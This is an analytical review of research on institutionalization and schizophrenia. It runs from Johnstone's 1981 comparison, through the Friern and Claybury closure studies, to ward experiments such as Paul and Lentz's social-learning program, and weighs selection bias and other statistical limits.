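*Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia* (Johnstone, Owens and colleagues, 1981) compared 120 people with schizophrenia, discharged five to nine years earlier, with 510 in-patients from an earlier study. Eve Johnstone's team at Northwick Park Hospital, in Harrow, traced the discharged patients and examined their mental state, cognitive ability, behavior and neurological condition. All 120 met the Feighner criteria, a strict research definition that requires at least six months of illness and so excludes people who recovered from one short breakdown.

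After allowing for age and length of illness, Johnstone and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in positive symptoms, negative symptoms or behavior. The in-patients did worse only on cognitive tests. They concluded that the disease causes the deficits, and that any effects of institutionalization are "relatively small".

The study found no difference, and it was large enough that it should have detected a large hospital effect on negative symptoms, of the kind Barton's description suggests. A simple comparison of 120 people with 510 has a margin of error of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), and somewhat more after the adjustments.

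Adjusting for age and length of illness may hide an effect of the hospital, because patients who have never left have been in hospital for nearly as long as they have been ill. If the in-patients had been ill for much longer than the discharged patients, the adjustment removes any deficit associated with the extra years, even though the hospital might have caused part of it. The adjustment is most trustworthy when many of the discharged patients had been ill for as long as the in-patients.

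Mathai and Gopinath (1986), in *Deficits of Chronic Schizophrenia in Relation to Long-Term Hospitalisation*, made a similar comparison in India. They examined 80 people with chronic schizophrenia and 16 with manic-depressive psychosis (now called bipolar disorder). Some were out-patients, some attended day care, and some were long-stay patients in two mental hospitals with different social conditions. The study therefore combined Johnstone's comparison with one like Wing and Brown's. Mathai and Gopinath found that long-term hospital care had little effect on the deficits and, like Johnstone, attributed them to the disease.

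Their study is weaker evidence than Johnstone's. If the 80 patients divided evenly among the four settings, each group had 20 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between any two would be around 0.6 of a standard deviation, enough to hide a substantial effect. They also report that the deficits had no significant relation to length of stay, age, treatment or length of illness. The lack of a relation to length of stay does not show that the hospital had no effect, although it is usually read that way. By the same reasoning, the lack of a relation to length of illness would show that the illness had no effect, which nobody believes. More likely, the deficits appeared early and then stayed level. That fits Wing's 1962 findings on symptoms, but it leaves open what caused the deficits in the first year or two.

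The 16 manic-depressive patients allow another comparison. If two people have lived on the same ward for the same number of years, and only the one with schizophrenia is apathetic, the ward alone cannot be responsible. *Institutionalisation and the Outcome of Functional Psychoses*, published in 1985 by Johnstone, Owens and two other colleagues, pursued this idea by comparing long-stay patients with schizophrenia and with manic-depressive illness, and it became part of the argument that illness was responsible. The design has two limits. Most people with manic-depressive illness recover between episodes, so those who stay in a hospital for decades are an unusual group. A ward might also harm people with schizophrenia more than others, in which case a difference between the diagnoses would not rule out the ward as a cause. Wing and Brown's theory was about schizophrenia in particular and did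 not require everyone to be equally vulnerable.

### Katona's objections and the reply

In 1982 the *British Journal of Psychiatry* printed an exchange of letters between Katona, Johnstone and colleagues. Katona worked at Fulbourn, the hospital that David Clark had set out to reform. Katona disputed the Northwick Park group's larger claim that schizophrenia produces a "defect state" with a basis in brain structure, but did not defend Barton.

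| Katona's objection | The reply |
|---|---|
| Nurses rated the in-patients' behavior and relatives rated that of the discharged patients, so the ratings may not be comparable | Interviewers filled in the schedule for both groups, using information from whoever regularly cared for the patient |
| Neurological abnormalities went together with the other deficits only among the in-patients, and apart from certain movement disorders they were very rare in both groups | The 1981 paper was about institutions and did not deal with brain structure at all |
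| The in-patients did much worse on cognitive tests, even after the adjustments | The paper had already discussed at length whether this difference came before the illness, early in it, or late as a result of hospital care |
| Negative symptoms and cognitive deficits were closely linked among in-patients but only loosely among the discharged | No specific answer |
| Only the in-patients showed the full pattern of disability, probably because people that disabled could not get out | The discharged patients had been fit enough to leave, so they must once have been better off, and except on cognitive tests they had lost that advantage |

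The answer about ratings is only partly satisfactory, because the interviewer who fills in the form still depends on what the informant says. A nurse tends to compare a patient with the rest of the ward, while a mother compares her son with what he was like at eighteen. If so, nurses would describe the same level of apathy more mildly than relatives would, and the in-patients would look better than they were, which could hide a hospital effect. Johnstone and colleagues said that the ratings were as comparable as they could be, but they may still not have been comparable enough to rule this out.

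The fourth objection is weaker than it looks. Katona pointed out that the link between negative symptoms and cognitive deficits was significant at P < 0.001 among the in-patients but only at P < 0.05 among the discharged patients. A P value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if none existed, and it depends heavily on the number of people in the study. A modest correlation of 0.2 gives a P value of about 0.03 in a group of 120 and about 0.000005 in a group of 510. The link could therefore have been equally strong in both of Katona's groups.

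The cognitive difference is real, and Johnstone and colleagues did not deny it. Of the three origins they listed, only the last would implicate the hospital. The other two, that the in-patients had always done worse on such tests or had declined early and so were never discharged, would be selection. The 1981 study tested patients only once, so it could not distinguish between these origins. Katona also preferred selection, so neither side was arguing that hospitals caused the deficits. Katona's letter therefore does not support Barton's theory, though it does warn that the two groups may not have been alike.

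Timothy Crow, who co-wrote the 1981 paper, also wrote a letter about the brain. He listed ten studies, nine of them using CT scans, and noted that intellectual impairment, resistance to treatment and negative symptoms had each been associated with structural abnormalities in at least two, while positive symptoms had not. This suggested that negative symptoms have a physical basis that the ward atmosphere could not produce. But Crow included only studies that had found a link between the scans and some feature of the patient's condition. Without knowing how many studies found no such link, readers cannot judge how much weight to give two positive results.

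### Discharged patients as a comparison group

Selection alone should make in-patients look worse than discharged patients, and any harm done by hospitals should widen the gap. Yet Johnstone and colleagues found the same level of negative symptoms in both groups.

Suppose, for example, that at the time of discharge the leavers scored 3 on a scale of negative symptoms and the stayers scored 5, and that several years later both groups scored 6. The leavers would have got worse by three points and the stayers by one, which is the opposite of what Barton would have predicted.

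There are several ways to explain a decline like that:

- **The illness has a limit.** Schizophrenia may bring most chronic patients down to a similar level sooner or later, and the stayers simply got there first. This is roughly what Johnstone and colleagues believed.
- **The leavers left at a good moment.** Symptoms come and go, and doctors discharge people when they are doing well. Anyone assessed at their best and again at a random time years later will tend to look worse, even if they have not declined at all.
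- **Life outside was just as bad.** A man in a rented room with no job, no visitors and no reason to get up lacks most of what Barton thought patients lacked, and he has no nurse to make him come to meals.

The third explanation undermines the inference. The study compared life in a hospital with the lives these 120 people actually had, so it does not show how they would have done with work and company. If Barton was right that empty days can cause apathy anywhere, empty days in a hospital and in a bedsit could produce equal scores. A researcher would then find no effect of the hospital, although the patients' surroundings had harmed all of them.

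The 120 had also been in-patients. If life on a ward causes lasting damage within the first months, they would have been harmed too. To rule this out, Johnstone and colleagues would have needed people with equally severe schizophrenia who had never been in hospital, and there can't have been many in Britain at that time.

Johnstone's 1981 study is strong evidence against one version of the theory, in which years on a ward steadily cause much more apathy than life outside would have. It is much weaker evidence that surroundings don't matter. Wing and Brown compared good hospitals with bad ones, and none of Johnstone's findings contradict the difference they reported.

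### Symptoms with more than one cause

Part of the disagreement comes from treating negative symptoms as one thing. Freeman, in a letter printed just before Katona's, argued that they are the foundation of schizophrenia. On this view, patients first lose voluntary control over thought and movement, and delusions and hallucinations appear only because of this loss. Negative symptoms would therefore always be present, even during acute attacks, when positive symptoms are more conspicuous. If Freeman was right, negative symptoms in discharged patients can be explained without reference to the patients' surroundings.

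The modern distinction between primary and secondary negative symptoms recognizes that both the illness and the surroundings can cause them. The older surveys did not make this distinction. Wing and Brown's category of clinical poverty and Johnstone's negative features both include symptoms regardless of cause. Mosolov and Yaltonskaya's figures showed that secondary symptoms are common, though depression and drug side effects probably cause more of them than hospital wards do.

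With this distinction, both sets of findings can be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the illness gives a typical patient 4 points of withdrawal and an empty life adds 2 more. Patients in a good hospital score 4 and patients in a bare one score 6, as Wing and Brown would expect. Discharged patients with nothing to do also score 6, so someone who compares them with patients in the bare hospital finds no difference and concludes that the illness causes all of the withdrawal. The surveys are consistent with a pattern like this.

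The distinction is hardest to apply to long-stay patients. A common research definition of primary symptoms, the deficit syndrome that William Carpenter and colleagues proposed in 1988, requires them to have lasted at least a year, including periods when the patient was otherwise stable. This works fairly well for ruling out causes that come and go, such as depression or a course of medication. But the effects of twenty years on the same ward would be as constant as those of the illness, and a careful psychiatrist could easily classify them as primary.

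### A fourth hospital in 1990

Thirty years after the original survey, Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, used Wing and Brown's instruments to assess the long-stay patients with schizophrenia in a fourth British hospital. The hospital had improved in some ways, with far more nurses per patient than in 1960. But the patients spent more time doing nothing than those in the worst of the three original hospitals. Four-fifths of them did nothing for over five hours a day.

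Curson and colleagues found no significant difference in severity of illness between these patients and the patients of 1960. If idleness causes clinical poverty, the later group should have been in a terrible state. Within the hospital, the link between social poverty and clinical poverty was much weaker than Wing and Brown had found. Reluctance to leave was unrelated to length of stay, which contradicts the central finding of Wing's 1962 survey.

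Some of this could have happened even if Wing and Brown were right. The first survey compared three hospitals chosen for their contrasts, while the fourth hospital had only its own internal variation. If nearly everyone is idle for five hours a day, idleness cannot explain much of why one patient is more withdrawn than another. A correlation of 0.5 between social and clinical poverty falls to about 0.28 if the spread of social conditions is halved, even though a given change in conditions still makes the same difference to a patient.

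The patients had also changed, because a hospital that has spent years discharging everyone it can is left with those it could not place. That may be why length of stay no longer predicted attitudes, since by 1990 many of the patients who wanted to leave, and could, would already have done so. By the late 1980s the government planned to close most mental hospitals within ten years. For *Psychiatric morbidity of a long stay hospital population with chronic schizophrenia*, Curson, Patel and colleagues (1988) surveyed 222 long-stay patients at one hospital because they doubted that community services could cope with such patients.

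However, this selection makes the result on severity more puzzling. The patients left in 1990 were probably the sicker ones, and they were certainly idler than the patients of 1960, so on Wing and Brown's theory they should have looked worse on both counts, but they looked about the same. Better treatment might have made up the difference, or the extra nurses might have helped in ways that a record of idle hours does not capture. The simplest reading is that idleness matters less than Wing and Brown thought. The fourth hospital is the best evidence for this in these surveys, although it is only one hospital.

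The idle hours are also hard to interpret because a time sheet doesn't show why a patient sat idle. There were more nurses than ever, so a shortage of staff cannot explain it. Either the nurses spent their time on something other than getting patients to do things, which would be a failing of the hospital, or they tried and the patients would not join in, which is close to the definition of avolition.

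Wing (1992) replied in the same issue with *Comment on Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years On*. He congratulated Curson and colleagues on behalf of himself and Brown, and hoped they were wrong to think that nobody could ever carry out such a survey again. He called his comment preliminary. The results had intrigued him and Brown enough that they wanted to reanalyze their own 1960s data, but they would first have to rebuild the database, which would take some time.

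Abrahamson, who had disputed part of the concept, defended it more fully in *Institutionalisation and the Long-Term Course of Schizophrenia* (1993). He argued that institutionalization is a valid concept when considered together with the course that schizophrenia takes over decades. He found it ironic that Johnstone, Mathai and Gopinath, and Curson had cast doubt on the concept just as the closing of the hospitals was exposing the practices it referred to. He thought this gap between theory and practice might be dangerous, presumably because planners who believed that surroundings make no difference would have little reason to provide good ones.

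His evidence on that course came partly from Goodmayes, where he and a colleague had studied 491 long-stay patients in the 1970s. Half of them had been in the hospital for twenty years or more, and one in twenty for fifty years. Abrahamson recalls that the team first assumed these patients had become steadily more institutionalized. After getting to know many of them and reading their case notes year by year, the team found that the patients' present states strikingly resembled their states on admission, with long stable periods in between. He doesn't say how many patients this was true of, and a team that sees a resemblance in a few files may start to see it in others. But the finding agrees with Wing's that symptoms did not worsen after the second year, and with the flat results of Mathai and Gopinath.

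It also agrees with what happens to patients whom doctors follow from their first admission. Abrahamson describes how Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who named schizophrenia, kept believing that nothing could stop the disease, partly because he lost sight of patients who had recovered enough to go home. His son Manfred assessed 208 patients at regular intervals and concluded that a fifth had been stable for twenty years or longer, and that another 35% had only mild psychotic symptoms. Whether doctors blamed the disease or the hospital, their belief in relentless decline therefore came partly from seeing a selected group of patients.

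A long plateau in patients' condition is evidence against the idea that institutions make people steadily worse, but it does not show that institutions are harmless. Many people with schizophrenia improve at some point, as Manfred Bleuler's patients did, and a ward with nothing to do and no visitors might prevent that improvement without making anyone worse. The case notes of such a patient would record unchanging silence and withdrawal for thirty years, and would be indistinguishable from those of someone whose illness had never lifted.

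## What happened when hospitals reformed or closed

Reforming a ward or moving patients out of it can show whether the ward or the illness keeps them silent and withdrawn. English hospitals did both on a large scale, with reforms in the 1960s and closures in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers measured the same patients before and after.

Measuring the same patients at two different times removes most of the selection problem. A woman who was unusually withdrawn when she arrived will tend to be withdrawn at both measurements, so her starting point cannot explain a change from one to the other. A researcher who followed individual patients in the hypothetical hospital described earlier would have seen that nobody's apathy changed.

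But other things change along with the surroundings. Patients get older, which may make them less aggressive but also less able to walk to the shops. Doctors switch them to new drugs. A reform often brings in keen staff who pay patients more attention, which might help for a while whatever else the reform involved. The people rating patients usually know what result to expect. A comparison group of similar patients who stay in the hospital controls for ageing, and for new drugs if both groups get them. But it also reintroduces selection bias, because hospitals choose who leaves first and tend to choose the most able.

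### Wing and Brown's repeat surveys

Wing and Brown went back to two of their three hospitals, Mapperley and Severalls, in 1962. They surveyed all three in 1964 and collected more data in January 1968. *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964* (Wing, 1970) describes their precautions. They re-interviewed every patient still in hospital, usually got their information from different nurses, and had a different person count each patient's possessions. They did not look up their old notes before making new ones, which kept them from copying earlier answers, but they knew which survey came later and what their theory predicted.

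They predicted that if conditions improved, flat emotion, scant speech and social withdrawal would ease, mostly in the patients whose own surroundings had changed. Delusions and other florid symptoms would change less, and attitudes to discharge would show no net change. Any improvement would also be independent of changes in the type or dose of phenothiazines, the main antipsychotic drugs of the time. The prediction about florid symptoms is especially useful because a rater who saw improvement everywhere would probably have seen it in delusions too.

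The main prediction held. *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation* (Csipke, Flach and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the results. Social poverty lessened in all three hospitals between 1960 and 1964, and negative symptoms eased over the same period. The best predictor of improvement was a drop in the time a patient spent doing nothing. Even the patients who had been the most unwell, with the least company and the least to do, improved somewhat as their surroundings became more stimulating.

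Wing (1970), in *Institutionalism and schizophrenia*, found it very difficult to resist the conclusion that the environment produced "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of long-stay patients' disability. In his theory, even impairments that came from the illness itself could vary with social conditions, so a hospital could be partly responsible for a symptom it had not created. Curson and colleagues, however, described the same surveys as having found a weak causal relationship in a proportion of the patients.

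The more cautious description is probably fairer, because withdrawal can cause idleness as well as result from it. In the 1960s data, time spent doing nothing had a correlation of 0.63 with social withdrawal and almost none (−0.08) with delusions, which is consistent with either direction of cause. If a woman's illness eases, she may start going to the workshop, and her idle hours will fall because she is better. Idleness and withdrawal both changed between 1960 and 1964, but that does not show which changed first.

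The illness eased in three hospitals at once, though, so an outside cause common to all three probably helped, and the better wards are the obvious candidate. Wing and Brown had no fourth hospital that stayed as bleak as before, so they could not rule out other changes of the early 1960s.

Wing also warned that reform "may itself have a natural history and an end", and he seems to have been right. Besides the idleness that Curson and colleagues found in 1990, Csipke and colleagues found that patients on eight London wards spent only about three and a half hours a week in group activities, less than in even the least active of the three hospitals in the 1960s. More than a quarter took part in none. Most of these patients had been in hospital for only weeks or months, so the findings can't show the effects of a long stay, but they do offer evidence about why patients sit idle. Those who attended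 no activities had more negative symptoms than the rest, so illness may explain their inactivity. But the number of activities a patient attended had no significant correlation with symptoms, so illness does not explain why most patients did so little.

### The closure of Friern and Claybury

The largest study of hospital closure began in 1985, when the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) began following the long-stay patients of Friern and Claybury, two big hospitals in north London. *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) summarizes 13 years of this work. Among patients who had stayed for over a year and did not have dementia, the team assessed all of those at Friern and some at Claybury. The hospitals discharged 670 of the patients assessed. About a third of these were "new long-stay" patients, who had come from the admission wards and reached one year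 in hospital during the study.

Nearly 80% went to staffed houses with an average of eight residents. The move did not raise the rate of death or suicide, and the team estimated that only four people became homeless. Over five years, 38% went back into hospital at least once, and 10% were in hospital at the follow-up.

Leff and Trieman (2000), in *Long-stay patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals*, report that 126 of the 670 patients had died by the five-year follow-up. The team got data on 523 of the 544 survivors. Their symptoms and problem behavior had not changed overall, but they had gained domestic and community skills and made friends, some of whom they could confide in. They also had much more freedom, with an average of 10 rules and restrictions in the homes compared with 26 on the wards, and 84% wanted to stay where they were.

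The gains were uneven. Patients got better at using public transport and other local facilities. Their domestic skills improved in the first year, but they lost some of that improvement over the next four. They knew no more people in total than before, and only a small proportion of patients benefited from the new friendships. Most still led impoverished social lives. An earlier report on the first year, *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33* (Leff, Trieman and Gooch, 1996), also found that patients saw less of their relatives after discharge.

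Leff and colleagues attributed the remaining deficiencies to the nature of severe mental illness, but one of their own experiments suggests that neighbors also played a part. When Tooting Bec Hospital in south London was closing, the team ran an education campaign in a street with a staffed home for former patients, and only surveyed the neighbors in a second street with a similar home. In the first street, some neighbors visited the patients and invited them round, and the patients' social networks grew. None of this happened in the second street. This is weak evidence because the two streets may differ in many ways, but if friendlier neighbors can reduce patients' isolation, illness does not fully explain it.

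*The TAPS Project. 13* (Anderson, Dayson and colleagues, 1993) individually matched 278 leavers with similar patients who stayed in hospital, which gave TAPS a comparison group for the first year. After that year the leavers had more varied social networks, a higher proportion of friends in those networks, and more freedom to run their own lives. More of them also wanted to stay where they were. Psychiatrists had treated a patient's wish to stay in hospital as a sign of institutionalism, so it would be inconsistent to count the same wish as a success once the patient lives in a group home. But if patients simply grew content wherever they lived, leavers and stayers should have been equally content.

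This comparison covered only one year, and stayers became scarcer as the hospitals emptied. *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions*, a later one-year analysis, compared 494 leavers with only 279 stayers. Friern closed in 1993. The five-year results have no such comparison group, so they don't show how the leavers would have fared on the wards. During those years a growing number of leavers became incontinent or had trouble walking, as one would expect of ageing people. If their symptoms would also have worsened on the ward, then leaving helped them even though their symptom scores did not change. But Wing and Abrahamson had both found that long-stay patients' symptoms stayed roughly level over many years in hospital, so leaving probably made little difference to the average patient's symptoms.

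An average can hide improvement in some patients, however. *The TAPS Project. 22* (Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues, 1994) followed 114 of the early leavers and found that their neurotic symptoms and behavior improved between their first and fifth years outside the hospital. Their negative symptoms improved most notably. This is the best evidence from the project that life outside can ease negative symptoms.

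This finding comes from the patients with the best prospects, because the hospitals discharged their most able patients first. Care cost £347 a week for those who left in the first year and £819 for those who left in the eighth, which gives an idea of how much the later patients differed. If the 114 improved by one point on some scale and nobody else changed, the average for all 523 patients would improve by about a fifth of a point, which a researcher could easily miss. The flat overall result is therefore compatible with a real recovery among the healthier patients.

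It is harder to say whether leaving the hospital caused that recovery. The patients improved after their first year outside, long after they had left the ward rules behind. Perhaps drive takes years to return. But some people with schizophrenia improve late in life anyway, as many of Manfred Bleuler's patients did, and after the first year TAPS no longer compared the patients who had left with matched patients still on the wards.

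### The 72 "difficult to place" patients

In *Long-term outcome of long-stay psychiatric in-patients*, Trieman and Leff (2002) followed 72 patients for five years whom staff thought too disturbed, or too disturbing to the public, for an ordinary staffed home. On average, the patients were 45 years old and had been in hospital for only three years. Most had schizophrenia, and nearly half had recently been physically aggressive. In 1993 they moved to four special units, three of them on hospital sites, with up to 1.7 nurses per patient.

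The scores below are for the 61 people still alive after five years. Higher scores mean worse symptoms in the first row and better skills in the next four.

| Measure | Before the move | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative symptoms | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.82 |
| Domestic skills | 10.36 | 11.14 | 13.55 |
| Self-care | 20.49 | 20.53 | 23.84 |
| Social skills | 6.79 | 7.46 | 7.92 |
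| Activity in the community | 5.89 | 5.97 | 7.02 |
| Problem behaviors, total for the group | 130 | No change | 60 |

The patients hardly changed in the first year. Over the next four, they gained skills in every area and their problem behaviors fell by more than half. The share who were physically aggressive dropped from 47% to 7%. By the end, 29 of the original 72 (40%) had moved out, most to residential care homes and one to their own flat. But the group's negative symptoms got worse over the same five years, a change unlikely to be due to chance.

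Negative symptoms did not determine who got out, either. Patients who moved and those who stayed had nearly the same scores (1.81 and 1.83), but those who moved could do more for themselves and caused less trouble.

Trieman and Leff credit the units' rehabilitation programs with the new skills, but their data give some reason for doubt. Patients went to the four units according to where they came from, not how ill they were, so comparing the units is a rough natural experiment. One unit offered very little active rehabilitation, but the proportion of patients who moved out did not differ significantly between the units. This does not show that the programs were useless, because each unit had only 12 to 28 places and the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

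The patients may also have improved on their own. Staff had picked them out as especially difficult in 1993, and people picked at a bad time tend to get better. But most of that improvement should have come in the first year. Newer antipsychotics could also explain the change, since the share of patients taking them rose from 6% to more than 40%. Trieman and Leff think this unlikely, because a drug that helped should have reduced delusions or negative symptoms, and neither improved.

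Researchers rated symptoms by interviewing the patients, but senior care staff supplied the information on skills. Those staff were preparing the patients for discharge and may have noticed progress more readily than a lack of it, which would have inflated the gain in skills. Still, generous ratings alone would not have enabled 29 people to live in ordinary community homes, so some of the gain must have been real.

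### Why skills and drive can separate

Barton listed lost initiative and declining habits as features of a single disorder, but in London they didn't improve together. Skills improved among the 523 patients while symptoms stayed level. The difficult patients also gained skills, but their negative symptoms got worse.

A patient who moves from a large ward to a shared house may gain skills and a routine but have no more drive than before. On the ward he has little occasion to cook, because staff bring his meals. In a house with a kitchen, a rota and seven other residents, he may well learn to cook on Tuesdays, and after a few months do it without anyone telling him to. The skill and the routine make him much easier to house. On a free afternoon, though, he may still sit in his chair, speak only when someone speaks to him and show no interest in what he might do next week.

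The London results support the idea of institutionalization much more strongly for everyday skills than for drive. Patients got better at looking after themselves in different surroundings, which fits the view that wards had left them unable, or unused, to do so. If wards had also destroyed most patients' drive, and the damage was reversible, negative symptoms should have eased in more patients than just the early leavers. If the damage was permanent, a study of people leaving hospital cannot detect it.

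The negative symptom scale also measured drive imperfectly. An interviewer can observe a blank face and one-word answers, but not whether the patient starts anything on their own outside the interview. A patient's drive could have changed more or less than the interview showed.

### Other closures

This distinction makes some of the disagreement between studies look less serious. In *Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital*, Thornicroft, Bebbington and Leff (2005) followed 60 patients who left Cane Hill Hospital in south London after an average of about thirty years inside. They compared this group with 131 patients who stayed at Friern and Claybury, matched for age, sex and level of disturbed behavior. After a year, the researchers found no difference in symptoms, and the only difference they found in behavior was that the patients who left were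 less likely to act on bizarre ideas. They concluded that there was no evidence that institutionalism had eased.

But they had measured symptoms, disturbed behavior and social contacts, not whether patients could cook or catch a bus. Most of what they measured had stayed the same in the larger London study, while those practical skills had changed. One year may also have been too short, since the 72 difficult patients showed hardly any progress until after the first year. Members of the comparison group were getting some rehabilitation, and they too gained friends and confidants.

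The Cane Hill patients' attitudes fit poorly with Wing's idea that people gradually stop caring about life outside. Before they left, only a third wanted to stay in hospital. A year later, at least 85% of those who answered preferred their new homes, despite having spent thirty years on a ward. But only 40 patients answered, and those who did not may have included patients with no opinion.

In Italy, the Antonini hospital, on the edge of Milan, discharged its last 273 patients in 1998 and 1999. Of these, 110 went to nursing homes or other institutions. Researchers reassessed 137 of the others three or four years later and found that their symptoms had not changed. More of them now had little or no disability in everyday behavior, but the improvement was among patients of middling ability, not the most disabled. They had not improved in social roles such as worker or family member, but most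 had no job or family and so no chance to improve in those roles. The study had no comparison group, and the assessors knew the patients had left hospital.

Other studies found smaller or shorter-lived gains in skills. In Northern Ireland, 188 patients who left six hospitals between 1990 and 1992 showed little change in domestic or social skills after one and two years, although they were less depressed. *Better off in the community?* reported that 87 long-stay patients had better self-care and social functioning after a year outside hospital, but had lost these gains by the fifth year. Their domestic and community skills never improved.

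It is unclear why gains lasted in one place and faded in another. Ageing would erode skills everywhere, though the difficult patients were younger than most. Their staff were also trying to prepare them for another move, whereas people in ordinary group homes had usually arrived where they were going to stay. Just over half of the 502 staff TAPS surveyed in such homes had no formal qualification. A kind but untrained worker may find it quicker to do the cooking, so residents go back to having their meals brought to them. If that is part of the reason, the new homes could slowly reproduce the conditions Barton criticized.

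The longest follow-ups, from New England, show more improvement in symptoms. Courtenay Harding and colleagues (1987) traced 269 patients whom Vermont State Hospital had put through a rehabilitation program in the 1950s and then released. About 32 years later, between half and two-thirds had improved considerably or recovered. Since schizophrenia sometimes improves by itself over decades, that figure alone is weak evidence that the program helped. Michael DeSisto and colleagues (1995) therefore matched the Vermont patients with patients from a Maine state hospital that had run no comparable program. The Vermont patients were more likely to be working, had fewer symptoms and functioned better in the community.

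This suggests that surroundings can affect symptoms as well as skills, perhaps over a longer period than London's five years. But the two states compared may also have differed in jobs, housing or later treatment. The study also compares one way of leaving hospital with another, so it cannot show how much harm the hospital had done.

### Countries that still have many long-stay patients

Most Western countries emptied their large hospitals decades ago, but Japan did not. *Discrepancies between Self- and Clinical Staff Members' Perception of Cognitive Functioning* cites a 2017 survey that counted about 284,000 psychiatric inpatients in Japan, of whom more than 55,000 had been in hospital for over ten years and nearly 26,000 for over twenty. In 2004 the government adopted a policy of moving care into the community. Stays have become shorter on average, largely because hospitals discharge new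 patients sooner, but many existing patients have remained. According to *Mental health stigma and legal responses to defendants with mental health conditions*, a 2024 change in the law set a six-month limit on involuntary stays, with strict procedures for extending them.

The recent evidence from such countries is weaker than the London study. Some of it compares different people at one time, which brings back the selection problem. *Predictors of Psychosocial Functioning Among Long-stay Schizophrenia Patients* reports that long-stay patients in Malaysia scored about 70 on a scale of everyday functioning, while people with schizophrenia in a separate community sample scored about 84. The paper treats this gap as support for the view that long hospital stays cause impairment, but it could equally well arise because people who function badly are harder to discharge.

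*Aging of severely mentally ill patients*, which compared Swedish patients first admitted before and after psychiatric reform, has a similar weakness. The earlier group had spent an average of 4.3 years in institutions, and the later group about six months. But the earlier group had also first entered hospital younger, at 38 on average compared with 55, and more of them had a diagnosis of psychosis (53% compared with 30%). The researchers allowed for diagnosis, but an illness that puts someone in hospital at 38 may well be more disabling than one with the same diagnosis that does so at 55.

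Much of the other recent research counts readmissions. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services* (Dalton-Locke, Marston and colleagues, 2021) included 18 studies of programs for people leaving long-stay hospitals, but reviewed only hospital use and moves to more independent housing. *Mental health supported accommodation services* (McPherson, Krotofil and Killaspy, 2018) covered a much wider range of outcomes, but its firmest evidence on former long-stay patients was also about readmission and service use.

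*Rehospitalisation rates after long-term follow-up of patients with severe mental illness* (Sato, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2023) reports that long stays have become a national concern in South Korea, China, India and Singapore since the 2010s. Sato and colleagues searched nearly 12,000 records for studies of readmission after a stay of more than a year, and only three met their criteria. In the Czech Republic, 33% of patients were readmitted within a year. The figure was 51% after three to eight years in Japan and 55% after four to ten years in the United States. They rated the risk of bias in all three studies as serious or critical.

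They suspect that the figures depend partly on the help people got outside. The American patients went to supervised homes, while the Japanese patients lived alone or with their families when Japan had little community care. Readmission is also a poor measure of institutionalization, because a listless man in a staffed house may never go back to hospital, while an energetic one with recurring delusions may go back every year. The review found no long-term results on work, education or social participation. The Japanese study gave an employment rate, but only for immediately after discharge.

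## Experiments that changed patients' and residents' surroundings

The London hospitals chose which patients left first, so the people who moved were not fully comparable with those who stayed. In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets richer or freer surroundings, and when. Psychiatrists and psychologists have run such experiments on long-stay wards and in nursing homes since about 1960. In several, people who had seemed able to do little did noticeably more once staff treated them differently.

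### Work under active and passive supervision

Wing and Freudenberg (1961), in *The Response of Severely Ill Chronic Schizophrenic Patients to Social Stimulation*, gave 22 long-stay men a simple folding job in a hospital workshop for 16 weeks. Two nurses supervised them, passively in some periods and with active encouragement in others. Output rose sharply whenever encouragement began and fell sharply whenever it stopped. The researchers compared each man with himself, so selection cannot explain the result. A new drug or a remission might explain one rise, but is unlikely to explain repeated rises and falls that followed the researchers' timetable.

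Eleven of the men produced over 90% of the output under passive supervision, and only they got better with practice. The other eleven contributed 60% of the extra output that came with encouragement, and seven of them responded very markedly. For example, if the whole group had folded 100 pieces an hour under passive supervision and 150 under active supervision, the eleven better workers would have gone from about 90 pieces to 110, and the others from about 10 to 40.

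When a nurse encouraged them, at least seven men who looked almost incapable of work did much more of it than usual. They must already have been able to do it, since encouragement alone cannot restore a lost ability to fold something. While they worked, they also spent less time immobile or restless and showed fewer mannerisms (odd, repeated movements), which psychiatrists might otherwise have attributed entirely to the illness.

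However, the men had responded to encouragement without regaining their initiative. Most of the extra work disappeared when the nurses went back to passive supervision, and the men's behavior on the ward did not change at all. Sensible adaptation could explain this, since nobody rewarded work during the passive periods. Schizophrenia could also explain it, if the illness takes away the drive to begin a task but leaves a person able to respond to encouragement.

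The men all lived in one villa where, according to Wing and Freudenberg, the standard of social treatment was high, yet half of them did almost no work unless a nurse encouraged them. This makes it harder to blame a bleak ward for their inactivity, although they may have spent years in worse surroundings before.

### Three kinds of care for long-stay patients

Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz ran a much longer experiment in Illinois, published in 1977 as *Psychosocial Treatment of Chronic Mental Patients*. Their 84 patients had schizophrenia, were severely disabled and had spent an average of about 17 years in hospital. Paul and Lentz assigned matched groups of 28 to a social-learning program, a therapeutic community or ordinary care in a state hospital. The two new programs ran for up to four and a half years, and the researchers followed the patients for another 18 months.

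| | Social-learning program | Therapeutic community | Ordinary hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff did | Split tasks such as washing into small steps, prompted each step, and gave praise and tokens for success | Told patients what the community expected of them, and had groups of patients discuss problems and make decisions | Looked after patients and gave them drugs, but asked little of them |
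| What patients got for taking part | Tokens, which bought meals and small luxuries | Approval from staff and other patients | Nothing in particular |
| Waking hours with organized activity | About 85% | About 85% | About 5% |
| Patients on psychiatric drugs at the end (about 90% at the start) | 11% | 18% | 100% |
| Patients who left hospital and stayed out for at least 90 days | Over 97% | 71% | Under 45% |
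| Original patients who reached independent living without readmission | 11% | 7% | None |

The comparison between the two new programs is the clearest because the same staff worked in both and both kept patients equally busy. Neither extra attention nor a fuller day can therefore explain why many more people left from the social-learning program. The most likely reason is its method, in which staff taught small steps and rewarded each one immediately.

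The hospital comparison shows a larger difference but is harder to interpret. Patients in ordinary care had different staff, a different building and far less to do. By the end, they were also much more likely to be taking medication. If sedation was part of the problem, cutting medication could have helped patients in the new programs even without the tokens or meetings. The people running those programs may also have tried harder to find places for patients to go.

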